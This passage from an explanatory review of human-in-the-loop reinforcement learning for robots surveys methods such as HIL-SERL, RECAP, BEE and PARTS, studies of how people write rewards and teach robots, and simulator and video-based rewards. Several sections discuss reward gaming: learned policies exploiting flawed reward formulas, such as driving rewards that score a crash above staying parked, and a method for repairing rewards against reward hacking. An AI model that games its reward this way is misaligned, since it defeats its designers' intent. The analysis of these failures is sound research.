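The algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It moves its estimate of the expected total reward Q(s, a) towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. The robot therefore doesn't have to copy a correction. If it finds a faster movement than the operator's, that movement will earn a higher value.

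The tasks included fitting a memory card and a solid-state drive into a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, threading a timing belt over two pulleys, flipping an object in a pan, and using a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. On each of the 12 tasks, the trained policy succeeded in all 100 trials. A policy with a true success rate of 97 per cent would succeed in all 100 about one time in twenty, so the results don't rule out occasional failures. Luo and colleagues didn't vary the conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured places such as homes.

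One experiment compared HIL-SERL, which uses reinforcement learning, with a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the policy does badly and the policy learns by copying them. Both methods had the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. On the ten tasks where people could intervene, the DAgger policies succeeded 54 per cent of the time on average, and only 2 per cent on the timing belt. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster. This is strong evidence that the way a system uses corrections matters, though both methods had a supervisor.

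To measure what the human contributions added, the team removed them for three of the tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | No demonstrations or takeovers | 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | Full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 0 | 48 | 100 |
| Car dashboard | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flipping in a pan | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that corrections are crucial. This seems right for the dashboard task, where even about ten times the usual number of demonstrations didn't help. But the pan task needed no corrections, and for the Jenga task the team chose to use 30 demonstrations and no corrections, because a person can't usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke. Corrections appear to help most when the robot has to react to contact, for example when a card catches on the edge of its slot.

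In the pan task, plain copying succeeded 47 per cent of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46 per cent with 200, so adding more didn't help. Reinforcement learning that began with 200 demonstrations succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The demonstrations apparently brought the robot close enough to success that it could learn the rest through practice.

### When a rescue hides a mistake

Takeovers can also cause the learning algorithm to overvalue the robot's mistakes. Suppose the arm tilts the memory card badly and the operator straightens it and completes the insertion 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the tilt would appear from the recording to be worth about 0.67, although the robot would have received no reward without the operator. The algorithm should eventually correct this estimate, because it evaluates the policy's own next action rather than the operator's, but early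 in training it has little data on where that action leads.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) describes this problem, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* attributes it to treating every step of a rescued episode the same way. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the estimates and make training unstable. Their own operators started with long takeovers because short ones were not enough while the policy was immature, so the advice may be hard to follow.

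Some systems use the timing of a takeover as a separate signal. In *Res-HIL* (2026), when the person intervenes affects the reward, and the person's action is an example for the policy to copy. The operator needs different skills to provide each signal. Someone may notice immediately that an insertion is going wrong but still be clumsy at fixing it.

### π∗0.6: corrections for a large pretrained policy

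HIL-SERL trains a new policy for every task. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so it can often do part of a new task before any further training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, present such a model from the company Physical Intelligence, together with a training method called RECAP. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by various robots. For each new task, it learns from further demonstrations and then goes through one or more rounds of practice:

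1. The robot attempts the task. People label whether each attempt succeeded and may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The software uses these predictions to estimate whether each recorded action was better or worse than usual.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that marks which actions were better.

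At the end, the robot runs with that input set to "better". The estimate in step 3 is an advantage, as in COACH, but the software calculates it from predicted progress instead of a trainer's praise:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(later state) − V(current state)

Here V is the predicted total reward from a state onwards. Suppose a task takes at most 1,000 steps and each step gives a reward of −0.001. If the value function predicts that 500 steps remain, V is −0.50. If the robot then works for 50 steps and the prediction falls to 400, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.40 + 0.50 = +0.05, because the robot progressed twice as fast as expected. If it fumbles instead and the prediction rises to 550 steps, the advantage is −0.10.

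RECAP's training data includes demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and human corrections, which show how to recover from mistakes. Amin and colleagues describe their use of takeovers as a form of DAgger. With RECAP, the robot also learns from its own successes and failures.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Without interruption, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. It also assembled boxes for use in a factory. These conditions are much more realistic than a laboratory bench. However, the gains come from success labels, robot practice and corrections combined, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

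### BEE: corrections as limits

Copying a correction treats every part of it as equally deliberate. When a person guides a charger into a phone, the height of the hand may matter a lot and the rotation of one joint very little, so the rotation will vary from one correction to the next. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this variation to decide how closely the robot should follow the person.

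A frozen VLA proposes an action, and a small additional policy adjusts it. From the recorded takeovers, another network, the correction model, learns to predict how a person would change the proposal, and how much such changes vary in each dimension of the action. The robot should then satisfy

ρ = (1/D) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

where D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ is the robot's action in dimension i, âᵢ is the predicted human correction, σᵢ is its predicted spread, and ε is a fixed limit, which was 0.3 in the phone task. Within this limit, the robot chooses whatever promises the most reward without straying too far from the VLA's proposal.

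Consider a simplified case with two joints, where σ is 0.1 for the joint in which people are consistent and 0.3 for the joint in which they vary. A deviation of 0.1 in the consistent joint alone gives ρ = 0.5, which exceeds the limit, while the same deviation in the variable joint alone gives about 0.06, which is well within it. In recorded corrections for the phone task, the spread also differed about threefold between the arm's joints.

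Unlike the safety constraints on walking robots, this limit is meant to keep the policy close to what people do. It does not directly restrict force or damage. The robot can also exceed the limit during training, and in the phone task the share of violations settled well above zero.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways of improving the same VLA. RLT also uses takeovers, but it replaces the VLA's proposed action with the human's in the training data. DSRL learns to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions, and uses no takeovers. Every method had 90 episodes on each real task and 45 on the simulated one. For BEE and RLT, these included about 20 episodes of corrections that the team collected in advance. DSRL had additional practice episodes instead. The first four columns of figures give success rates in per cent, and the last two give the share of training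 steps that a person controlled.

| Task | Before | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 17.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 65.3 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

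BEE's average success rate was 91.2 per cent, compared with 57.5 for RLT and 42.1 for DSRL. On the three real tasks alone, the averages were about 92, 51 and 46 per cent, so the simulated task doesn't account for BEE's advantage. For the charger and cloth tasks, the success rates cover only the final, most precise phase.

BEE and RLT had the same VLA, the same kind of human help and the same budget, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of how a system uses corrections. When the team removed the correction model and trained the policy directly on people's raw actions, success on the snack packet also fell sharply. The comparison with DSRL is a weaker test of whether corrections help at all, because DSRL differs from BEE in more than the corrections.

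DAgger, a simpler form of copying, started from the same VLA and reduced success with the phone charger from 90 to 63 per cent. This suggests that a robot already good at a task can become worse at it by imitating corrections.

Zhao and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL on the snack packet and the simulated bowl. It never succeeded, even though people controlled more than 90 per cent of the training steps. HIL-SERL had to learn movements of up to a minute with no pretrained policy and only 70 practice episodes on the snack packet and 25 on the bowl. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is far too little, so the failure doesn't contradict the earlier results. It shows that takeovers can't replace practice, or a good starting policy, when the robot has very little of either.

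BEE still needed a lot of human help with some tasks. In the cloth task, people controlled about two-thirds of the steps even under the best method, and someone had to watch the rest.

### PARTS: no takeovers during practice

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, removed human corrections from practice altogether. Their system, PARTS, also starts with a frozen VLA, but it trains only the parts of a task where the VLA often fails. If the stages of a task succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the whole task succeeds with a probability of about

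p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · …

so one weak stage limits the result. With stages of 95, 95 and 40 per cent, the robot completes the task 36 per cent of the time. Raising the weakest stage to 80 per cent doubles that, while perfecting the other two would bring it only to 40.

People watch the VLA, identify the weak stages and write a short specification for each. For picking up Lego bricks, the specification lets a small additional policy change only how far the gripper opens or closes. An attempt succeeds if the robot lifts the brick at least 5 cm and holds it for one second. AI coding agents then write programs that determine when to switch on the additional policy, whether an attempt succeeded and how to reset for the next one. Nobody corrects the robot's movements during practice.

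In the Lego task, the share of bricks the robot sorted in time rose from 54 to 82 per cent after 17 minutes of practice. In a task that required unplugging a cable from one router and plugging it into another, the robot completed 10 of 20 attempts before training and 19 of 20 after 29 minutes of practice. In the hardest task, putting two earbuds into their charging case, full success quadrupled. Su and colleagues report that the average for the Lego and earbud tasks rose from 32 to 61 per cent. Given the Lego figures, this implies that full success with the earbuds rose from about 10 to 40 per cent, which is still low.

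These practice times leave out resets and pauses for computation. People also checked the success labels for the earbuds, did the resets the robot couldn't, and chose which trained version to continue with. Before practising, the VLA had learned from 100 demonstrations of the cable task, 282 of the earbud task and 500 of Lego sorting. Most of the earbud and Lego demonstrations came from a public collection.

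PARTS is a good counterexample to the idea that someone must stand ready to correct a robot in training. Su and colleagues also ran all the rival methods without corrections, including one that normally uses them, so the results don't show that corrections would have been useless. PARTS still requires knowledge of the task, since a person who specifies that only the gripper's opening needs to change has given the robot most of what it has to learn.

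### Reward, knowledge and protection

HIL-SERL provides the clearest test of whether a reward alone is enough for a robot to learn. The version without demonstrations or takeovers still received a reward from the success classifier, but it failed completely on all three tasks. The robot therefore could not learn precise work from a sparse reward alone in the time available.

The pan task isolates the effect of task knowledge fairly well, because demonstrations alone made the difference and a recorded demonstration can't stop a robot from breaking something. A person who takes over both shows the robot what to do and protects it from damage, so removing takeovers removes the knowledge and the protection together.

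None of these comparisons separates the protection a person provides from the training data they provide on a real robot. An experiment could do this by testing three conditions on the same robot. In the first, a person would stop dangerous actions, but the software would discard everything the person did. In the second, the person would only label recordings afterwards, as in DAgger. In the third, there would be no human help. Comparing collisions, broken parts and hours of repair across the three would show whether live supervision is worth paying for.

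Most of the published measurements don't cover prevented hardware damage. Goecks and colleagues present their method as safe training, but they count landings and recorded actions, not crashes. Zhao and colleagues and Su and colleagues each measure success and either the amount of human control or the length of practice. *Trial without Error* comes closest by counting catastrophes, but it does so in games rather than on robots.

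Luo and colleagues say that training did not damage the delicate motherboard parts, and the computer started up after the robot assembled it. The operator was one safeguard, but the controller also limited how hard the arm could press during contact, and that limit alone may have protected the parts.

A single training run without damage is also weak evidence that a robot can practise safely unsupervised. If the robot had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something in each episode, it would still get through 500 episodes without breaking anything about 61 per cent of the time. Researchers would need to run about 3,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a breakage, and a team that expects its robot to break has good reason not to do that.

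## Studies of the people who write rewards and teach robots

The experiments so far mostly measured how well the robot did. Step 4 of the argument also depends on the experts who write reward formulas and the users who teach by rating, demonstrating or correcting. Several research groups have studied these people directly.

### Experts and a four-number reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

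The team then watched 30 people each spend an hour designing a reward. Participants had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were PhD students. They had to train a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another, to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The creature is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

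A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward. Fifty-three per cent submitted a reward that failed to express the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the policy with the highest reward was not the best policy for the task. Most of these faulty rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

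One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid. The walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points, about ten steps of eating earn 10, and the walk back, hungry and thirsty, costs 9. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Standing at the water and drinking earns about 0.3 per step, so the best policy is never to eat. (The estimate ignores thirst on the way to the food, which would make the trip even less attractive.)

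Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the situations from best to worst and chose numbers to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time, a fact the designers of the circling bicycle had also overlooked.

Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward suits one learning algorithm or setting but does badly with others. They examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test makes overfitting fairly easy to find, because one better result from any discarded reward with any of the three algorithms was enough, and the team replaced the participants' own settings with standard ones.

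A larger computer experiment strengthens the finding. The team ranked 5,196 rewards for the same task by how well a program learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A designer who changes the discount factor may therefore need to rewrite the reward.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

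In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed published reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. They applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

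| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 they studied closely gave a guarantee that it was harmless |
| Ranking that contradicts common sense | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | No catastrophic cases; one car always kept to the centre of the track |
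| Missing goals | No count |
| Goals counted twice | No count |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The second check is simple arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives up to 10 points for the distance covered on a trip and subtracts 3 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car earns 0.

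For the third check, Knox and colleagues calculated how likely a trip must be to succeed before driving scores as well as staying parked. If G is the total reward, this probability p satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

If the collision penalty in the example is raised to 95 points, a halfway crash scores −90 and p becomes 0.9, so driving is the better choice under the formula as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Even under the strictest published reward, driving would be the better choice for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the team estimates drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

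Designers can defend some of this leniency. If the penalty is heavy from the start, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training.

### From grids and cars to arms and legs

The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent. Neither involved a robot arm or a walking robot. Knox and colleagues only suspect that the flaws are common in other fields. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) write in *RDA* that hand-crafted robot rewards are slow to design and hard to align with people's intentions, but they offer this as the motivation for automating reward design.

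Designers would probably also make the mistake of ignoring accumulation with robots, because robot rewards add up in the same way. A walking robot that earns points for speed and loses points for falling is rewarded in much the same way as the car. Before running the robot, a designer could compare the score for a fast run that ends in a fall with the score for standing still.

The percentages are much less likely to apply to robotics teams. Booth's participants had to finish a reward in an hour, while a robotics team can spend months on one, and the success of commercial quadrupeds that learned to walk suggests that repeated revision can produce a reward that works. Tasks such as inserting a memory card also have a clear test of success, so a bad reward will show up as a low success rate. Folding laundry has no such test, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not readily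 apply where people can't specify the true goal.

Revising a reward also takes longer on hardware. Booth's participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Testing four rewards on Minitaur, at two hours of practice each, would take eight hours of walking, plus resets. These studies therefore support a limited form of the milder version of step 2, which is that experts' early attempts at a reward are often wrong and finding the mistake may take several training runs.

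### Praise, hints and changing habits

People who score a robot's behaviour as it happens also use numbers in ways that the learning algorithm isn't designed for. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen game, to bake a cake. Participants could use the mouse at any moment to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could attach it to a particular object, but they couldn't give commands. All but one succeeded.

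The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. This makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. The program applied each reward to Sophie's last action, so a hint about the bowl could reinforce something unrelated, such as putting down the eggs.

Participants also gave mostly praise, with positive rewards making up 69.8 per cent of the total on average. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Several believed the robot would learn better from encouragement. The researchers suggest that others may have given up on criticism because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

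Generous praise can create the same problem as a badly shaped reward. Participants gave about 0.77 rewards per action. If every reward had been the same size, the average action would have earned 0.77 × (0.698 − 0.302), or about 0.3 points, so a program that adds up rewards could gain by taking longer to make the cake. TAMER avoids this by not adding up future ratings. Booth and colleagues connect their results on experts who write reward functions to a 2015 study by Knox and Stone, in which non-experts who gave feedback also largely ignored how rewards add up.

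Participants in a study by Thomaz and colleagues gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected the number to fall as people got used to the task. Participants explained that they gave more once they saw that their feedback was helping. In the COACH experiments, people praised the learner less as it improved. Both habits are sensible in a teacher, who has little reason to keep praising something the learner has mastered, but they cause problems when the software treats ratings as fixed scores.

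Software can accommodate some of these habits. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the simulated robot so that people could guide its next action. They report significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study.

### The work of showing a robot what to do

Recent studies on real arms provide better measurements for demonstrations. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a Franka arm to put a peg in a bowl, touch a point with a probe and wrap a cable around a fixture. They used three methods: pushing the arm by hand, steering it with a joystick, and moving a hand in front of a sensor. The robot then replayed each of the 168 recordings under its original conditions, usually at least three times. The table gives the average demonstration length and, in brackets, the percentage of successful replays.

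| Method | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding by hand | 17 s (88) | 20 s (83) | 24 s (58) |
| Joystick | 26 s (99) | 39 s (80) | 65 s (53) |
| Hand gestures | 38 s (93) | 42 s (72) | 75 s (49) |

Guiding the robot by hand was fastest for every task, and all eight participants found it easiest. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its mental demand at 1.7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick, partly because they had to break each joystick movement into separate shifts and rotations. However, the joystick was the least physically demanding method and worked best for the simple peg task.

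The failures matter for step 4 because they show that human input can also put the hardware at risk. Participants generally understood the goal, but they let objects slip, misaligned the probe, stopped wrapping too early or forgot the final placement. The researchers judged about 4 per cent of the demonstrations unsafe, meaning that replaying them could damage the robot or the task board. At that rate, a set of 30 demonstrations would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one unsafe recording. A policy trained on many demonstrations may not copy an unsafe one, and experienced operators would probably record fewer of them.

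Other studies also found guiding by hand easier. *DexDirect* (2026) reports an average workload score of 2.01 for directly guiding an arm, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two systems that steer it remotely. The largest differences were in mental demand, frustration and effort. The paper presents the method that scored best, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice with hand guidance than with virtual reality controls or a SpaceMouse, the device that HIL-SERL's operators used.

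Correcting a robot takes good timing as well as control. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025), non-experts found it hard to tell when to start and stop correcting it, and they often kept going until the task was over. Five of them mentioned the problem in their comments. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers like these.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants used corrections to guide a robot arm that was learning to carry a mug of coffee upright and away from people and electronics. They reported a low workload overall, but the researchers think this may be because participants had no time pressure and received no explicit feedback on their performance.

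The average times in the study by Vanc and colleagues add up to only about 13 minutes of recorded demonstration per person, which is little evidence of how tired people get when they supervise a robot for four hours. Measurements of reaction delay and of disagreement between raters are also hard to find. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi treat some delay as unavoidable. At 20 steps a second, a person who reacts after half a second is responding to an action the robot took ten steps earlier. The 10 per cent of random answers in the preference experiments of Christiano and colleagues was a modelling assumption, so it isn't evidence of how often people err or disagree.

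### Easy answers carry little information

In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık (2025) argues that the usual kinds of human input suit non-experts poorly. To specialize a large pretrained policy, researchers commonly collect hundreds of demonstrations per task, usually by remote control, which is slow, costly and impractical for most users. Comparisons and ratings are easy to give but provide so little information that the robot may need many more rounds. He also considers all these methods unnatural, since people usually teach each other by talking or by doing the task themselves.

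A demonstration contains much more information than a comparison. Each two-way comparison gives at most one bit, so the 900 used to train OpenAI's simulated backflip gave at most 900 bits. A 20-second demonstration on a seven-jointed arm, recorded 20 times a second, contains 2,800 joint speeds, although neighbouring values are similar and many don't matter for the task.

Bıyık reports that asking people to make the comparisons expected to be most informative made learning about ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. Commenting in ordinary language took people almost half as long as making comparisons, because they had to watch only one attempt before responding.

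The table below compares the burdens. The times come from different tasks and are only rough guides.

| Input | What the person must be able to do | Time | Typical errors | At the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Program, and foresee how rewards add up | About two hours for the backflip | Missing goals, rewards for stalling | No |
| Live rating | Recognize a good action quickly | Moments each, plus watching | Hints taken as feedback, too much praise, shifting standards | No, but needs a live view |
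| Comparison | Tell which attempt is better | 3 to 10 seconds | Misleading camera angles | No |
| Demonstration | Do the task through the robot | 17 to 75 seconds | Slips, poor alignment, forgotten steps | Yes when guiding by hand |
| Intervention | Notice trouble early and fix it | Seconds to minutes, plus watching | Starting late, continuing too long | Usually |

### Are human judgements easier to correct?

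People can spoil a written reward or a rating by ignoring how rewards add up, overlooking a goal or misjudging what the software will do with a number. The fact that people know what they want is therefore not enough reason to prefer human feedback. A better reason would be that its mistakes are easier to correct, since a user can answer another question without rewriting a formula.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, come closest to testing this. Their method keeps the designer's formula and adds a learned correction g:

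r_new = r_written + g

The software trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. A person chooses the better attempt in each pair, these choices train g, and the cycle repeats. In the driving example above, the formula gave 2 points to a crash and 0 to staying parked. If the person prefers the parked car, the software can correct the order by lowering the crash's score or raising the parked car's. The method favours lowering the crash's score, because many cases of reward gaming come from formulas that score some behaviour too highly. It is also designed to leave the formula unchanged wherever it already matches the person's preferences.

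On a set of simulated problems known for reward gaming, repairing a flawed reward formula consistently matched or outperformed learning a reward from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons, which suggests that even a bad formula contains useful knowledge. This is good evidence for combining written formulas with comparisons. However, the comparisons were made by a program that had access to the true reward, so the experiments did not include the hints, excessive praise or shifting standards that human teachers can introduce.

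Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not compare their method with editing the formula by hand, which they conjecture is slow and requires expertise that many users lack. No study seems to have tested whether people correct a robot faster by giving feedback than by editing the formula. Researchers could give two groups the same misbehaving robot and an hour to correct it, with one group editing the formula and the other answering comparison questions. They could then count the faults that remain in each group's robot.

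Formulas might do better in such a test than step 4 suggests, because anyone who can do the arithmetic can check whether a written reward favours a crash without training a policy. Knox and colleagues say their checks also work on learned rewards, but a reward model is a network with no readable terms, so finding the cause of a bad score is harder. Both groups would also have to notice the fault before they could correct it. The camera angle misled OpenAI's evaluators, so they had no reason to correct the simulated grasp.

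## Experiments that try to do without the human

People make mistakes when they write rewards and when they teach robots in person. If a machine could do either job adequately, step 4 of Goecks's argument would be much weaker, even if a careful expert could do it better. Researchers have tried simulators, reward models that take video as input, and training routines that need fewer resets and corrections.

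### Practice in a simulator

A simulator deals with steps 2 and 3 together, because crashes do no damage and the software can measure whatever the reward formula needs.

In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the humanoid robot maker Figure describes training a walking policy on thousands of simulated robots at once, which provided years of simulated practice in a few hours. Figure rewarded the robots for matching a commanded speed, using little power and moving like reference examples of human walking. It then ran the policy on its physical robots without further training. This is a company's account of its own product, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how rarely the robots fall.

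Each simulated robot had slightly different physical properties. Engineers call this *domain randomization*. The policy has to maximize its average score over many versions of the physics:

E_ξ[R(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one set of properties, such as masses and friction, and R(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns under them.

A gripper holding a cup shows why it helps to vary friction in the simulator. Two fingers can hold a 200-gram cup if 2μN is at least the cup's weight, about 1.96 newtons, where N is the force from each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, 1.96 newtons per finger is enough, and a policy might learn to squeeze with 2.5. If μ is 0.3 for the real cup, each finger has to apply about 3.3 newtons, so the cup slips. If the simulator varies μ between 0.2 and 0.8, a policy that never drops the cup has to squeeze with at least 4.9 newtons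 per finger, which is also enough to hold the real cup.

But the robot now squeezes two and a half times as hard as the original simulation required, which could crush a paper cup. A wet cup with a friction coefficient of 0.1 would still slip, because the engineers didn't include anything that slippery. Randomization also makes learning slower, as it did for OpenAI's block-turning policy.

### Where the transfer breaks

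Contact causes some of the worst simulation errors. When an arm moves through free space, a small error in the simulator leads to a small error in position, which the policy can correct at the next step. When the arm inserts a memory card into a slot, an error of one millimetre can make the card jam. The contact force also jumps from zero to a large value almost instantly, and simulators only approximate this because they calculate movement in short time steps and with simplified surfaces.

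Friction is difficult for a different reason. It depends on dust, moisture and wear, so even a careful measurement goes out of date.

Sensing adds delay and noise. A simulator can give the exact position of a cup the moment the policy needs it, but a camera image has to be captured and processed first. If the hand moves at half a metre per second and the image is 50 milliseconds old, the hand has travelled 2.5 cm since it was taken.

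Engineers can add delays and noise to the simulation, or calibrate its physics to match a real robot. *Physical AI* covers both calibration and randomization. Calibration still requires some hardware work, because someone has to run the robot to collect measurements.

*FetchMan* (2026) reports a success rate of 73.3 per cent on a physical Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, without further training in the real world. This is good evidence that simulated practice can transfer to a complicated machine, but the robot still failed in more than a quarter of its attempts. For a robot that handles breakable objects, that failure rate could bring back the repair costs that simulation was meant to avoid.

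Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that simulation also typically takes considerable effort, both to design the simulator and to deal with its differences from reality.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over some of the work of writing the formula. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a short description of the goal. The system then worked in a cycle:

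1. GPT-4 writes several reward programs.
2. The computer trains a policy with each one.
3. A separate measure of success identifies the best program.
4. GPT-4 receives a summary of how that program's reward terms changed during training, and writes new versions.

On 29 simulated tasks, the rewards from *Eureka* beat those written by human experts 83 per cent of the time. *Eureka* uses the same trial-and-error method as most practitioners in the survey by Booth and colleagues, but with many more trials. The number of trials is why it works so well and also why it needs a simulator. It tried 16 rewards in each of five rounds, and at two hours of practice per reward, Minitaur would have to walk for 160 hours to test all 80.

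People still supplied the measure of success. If it leaves something out, such as wear on the motors, nothing in the search favors a reward that includes it. *DrEureka* (2024), by some of the same researchers, extended the method to physical robots by having the language model also choose the ranges for domain randomization. The policies did about as well as those trained with human-designed settings, and one kept a four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball.

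More recent systems, such as PARTS and ENPIRE, use language models to write programs for the real robot too. These programs still need something to measure, so a model that judges the camera images directly is more useful when no sensor reading corresponds to success.

### Scoring a robot from video

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models to score an attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect result), given a video of it and the instruction. They chose a five-level score after an experiment in simulation, where policies trained with a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true reward. Policies trained with a learned score that only distinguished success from failure did much worse.

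Training such a model requires examples of failure, but most public collections of robot recordings contain only successes, so the team turned successes into failures. Language models wrote new instructions for existing videos, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Software also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Together with 7,337 episodes that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples. When the team left out the manufactured failures, the average error of the smaller of its two models rose from 0.845 to 1.450 levels.

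On 2,831 test episodes, the larger model was off by 0.665 levels on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691. The test labels are not fully independent, because GPT-5 mini had filtered the manufactured examples, and the person who checked each one saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons before accepting or rejecting it. The team also discarded rejected examples, so the test may contain too few difficult cases.

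The 1,000 test episodes whose scores originally came from human evaluators are a better guide. On these, the larger model's error was 0.768, a fairly small improvement from 0.847 before its special training. Accuracy also varied between robots, and the average error reached 1.394 levels on recordings of one two-armed robot.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a physical WidowX arm by reinforcement learning. The arm started with a pretrained policy that rarely succeeded and practised for 6,000 steps with each source of reward. The figures are percentage success rates, each from 20 trials.

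| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

RoboReward clearly worked as a reward on a real robot, and did better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. Rewards from a person worked better still on both tasks, but with 20 trials, even the gap of five successes on the monkey task could be due to chance.

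How much work the model saved is less clear. An episode lasted at most 70 steps, so the person had to label at least 86 episodes. At five seconds per label, that would take about seven minutes. The argument for an automatic reward is much stronger when a robot practises for weeks or nobody is nearby.

### Labels from the clock

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained their progress model without human scores. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording of a successful or demonstrated task and labelled each frame by the time elapsed, so a frame 30 per cent of the way through counts as 30 per cent progress. The recordings came from 24 collections showing real robots, simulated robots and people handling objects. These labels take little effort to produce, but a robot that pauses for half of a recording still gets credit for progress during the pause.

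The trained model's average error against such labels was 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.378 before training. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames are, a program that always answers 0.5 would do better than both, with an average error of 0.27.

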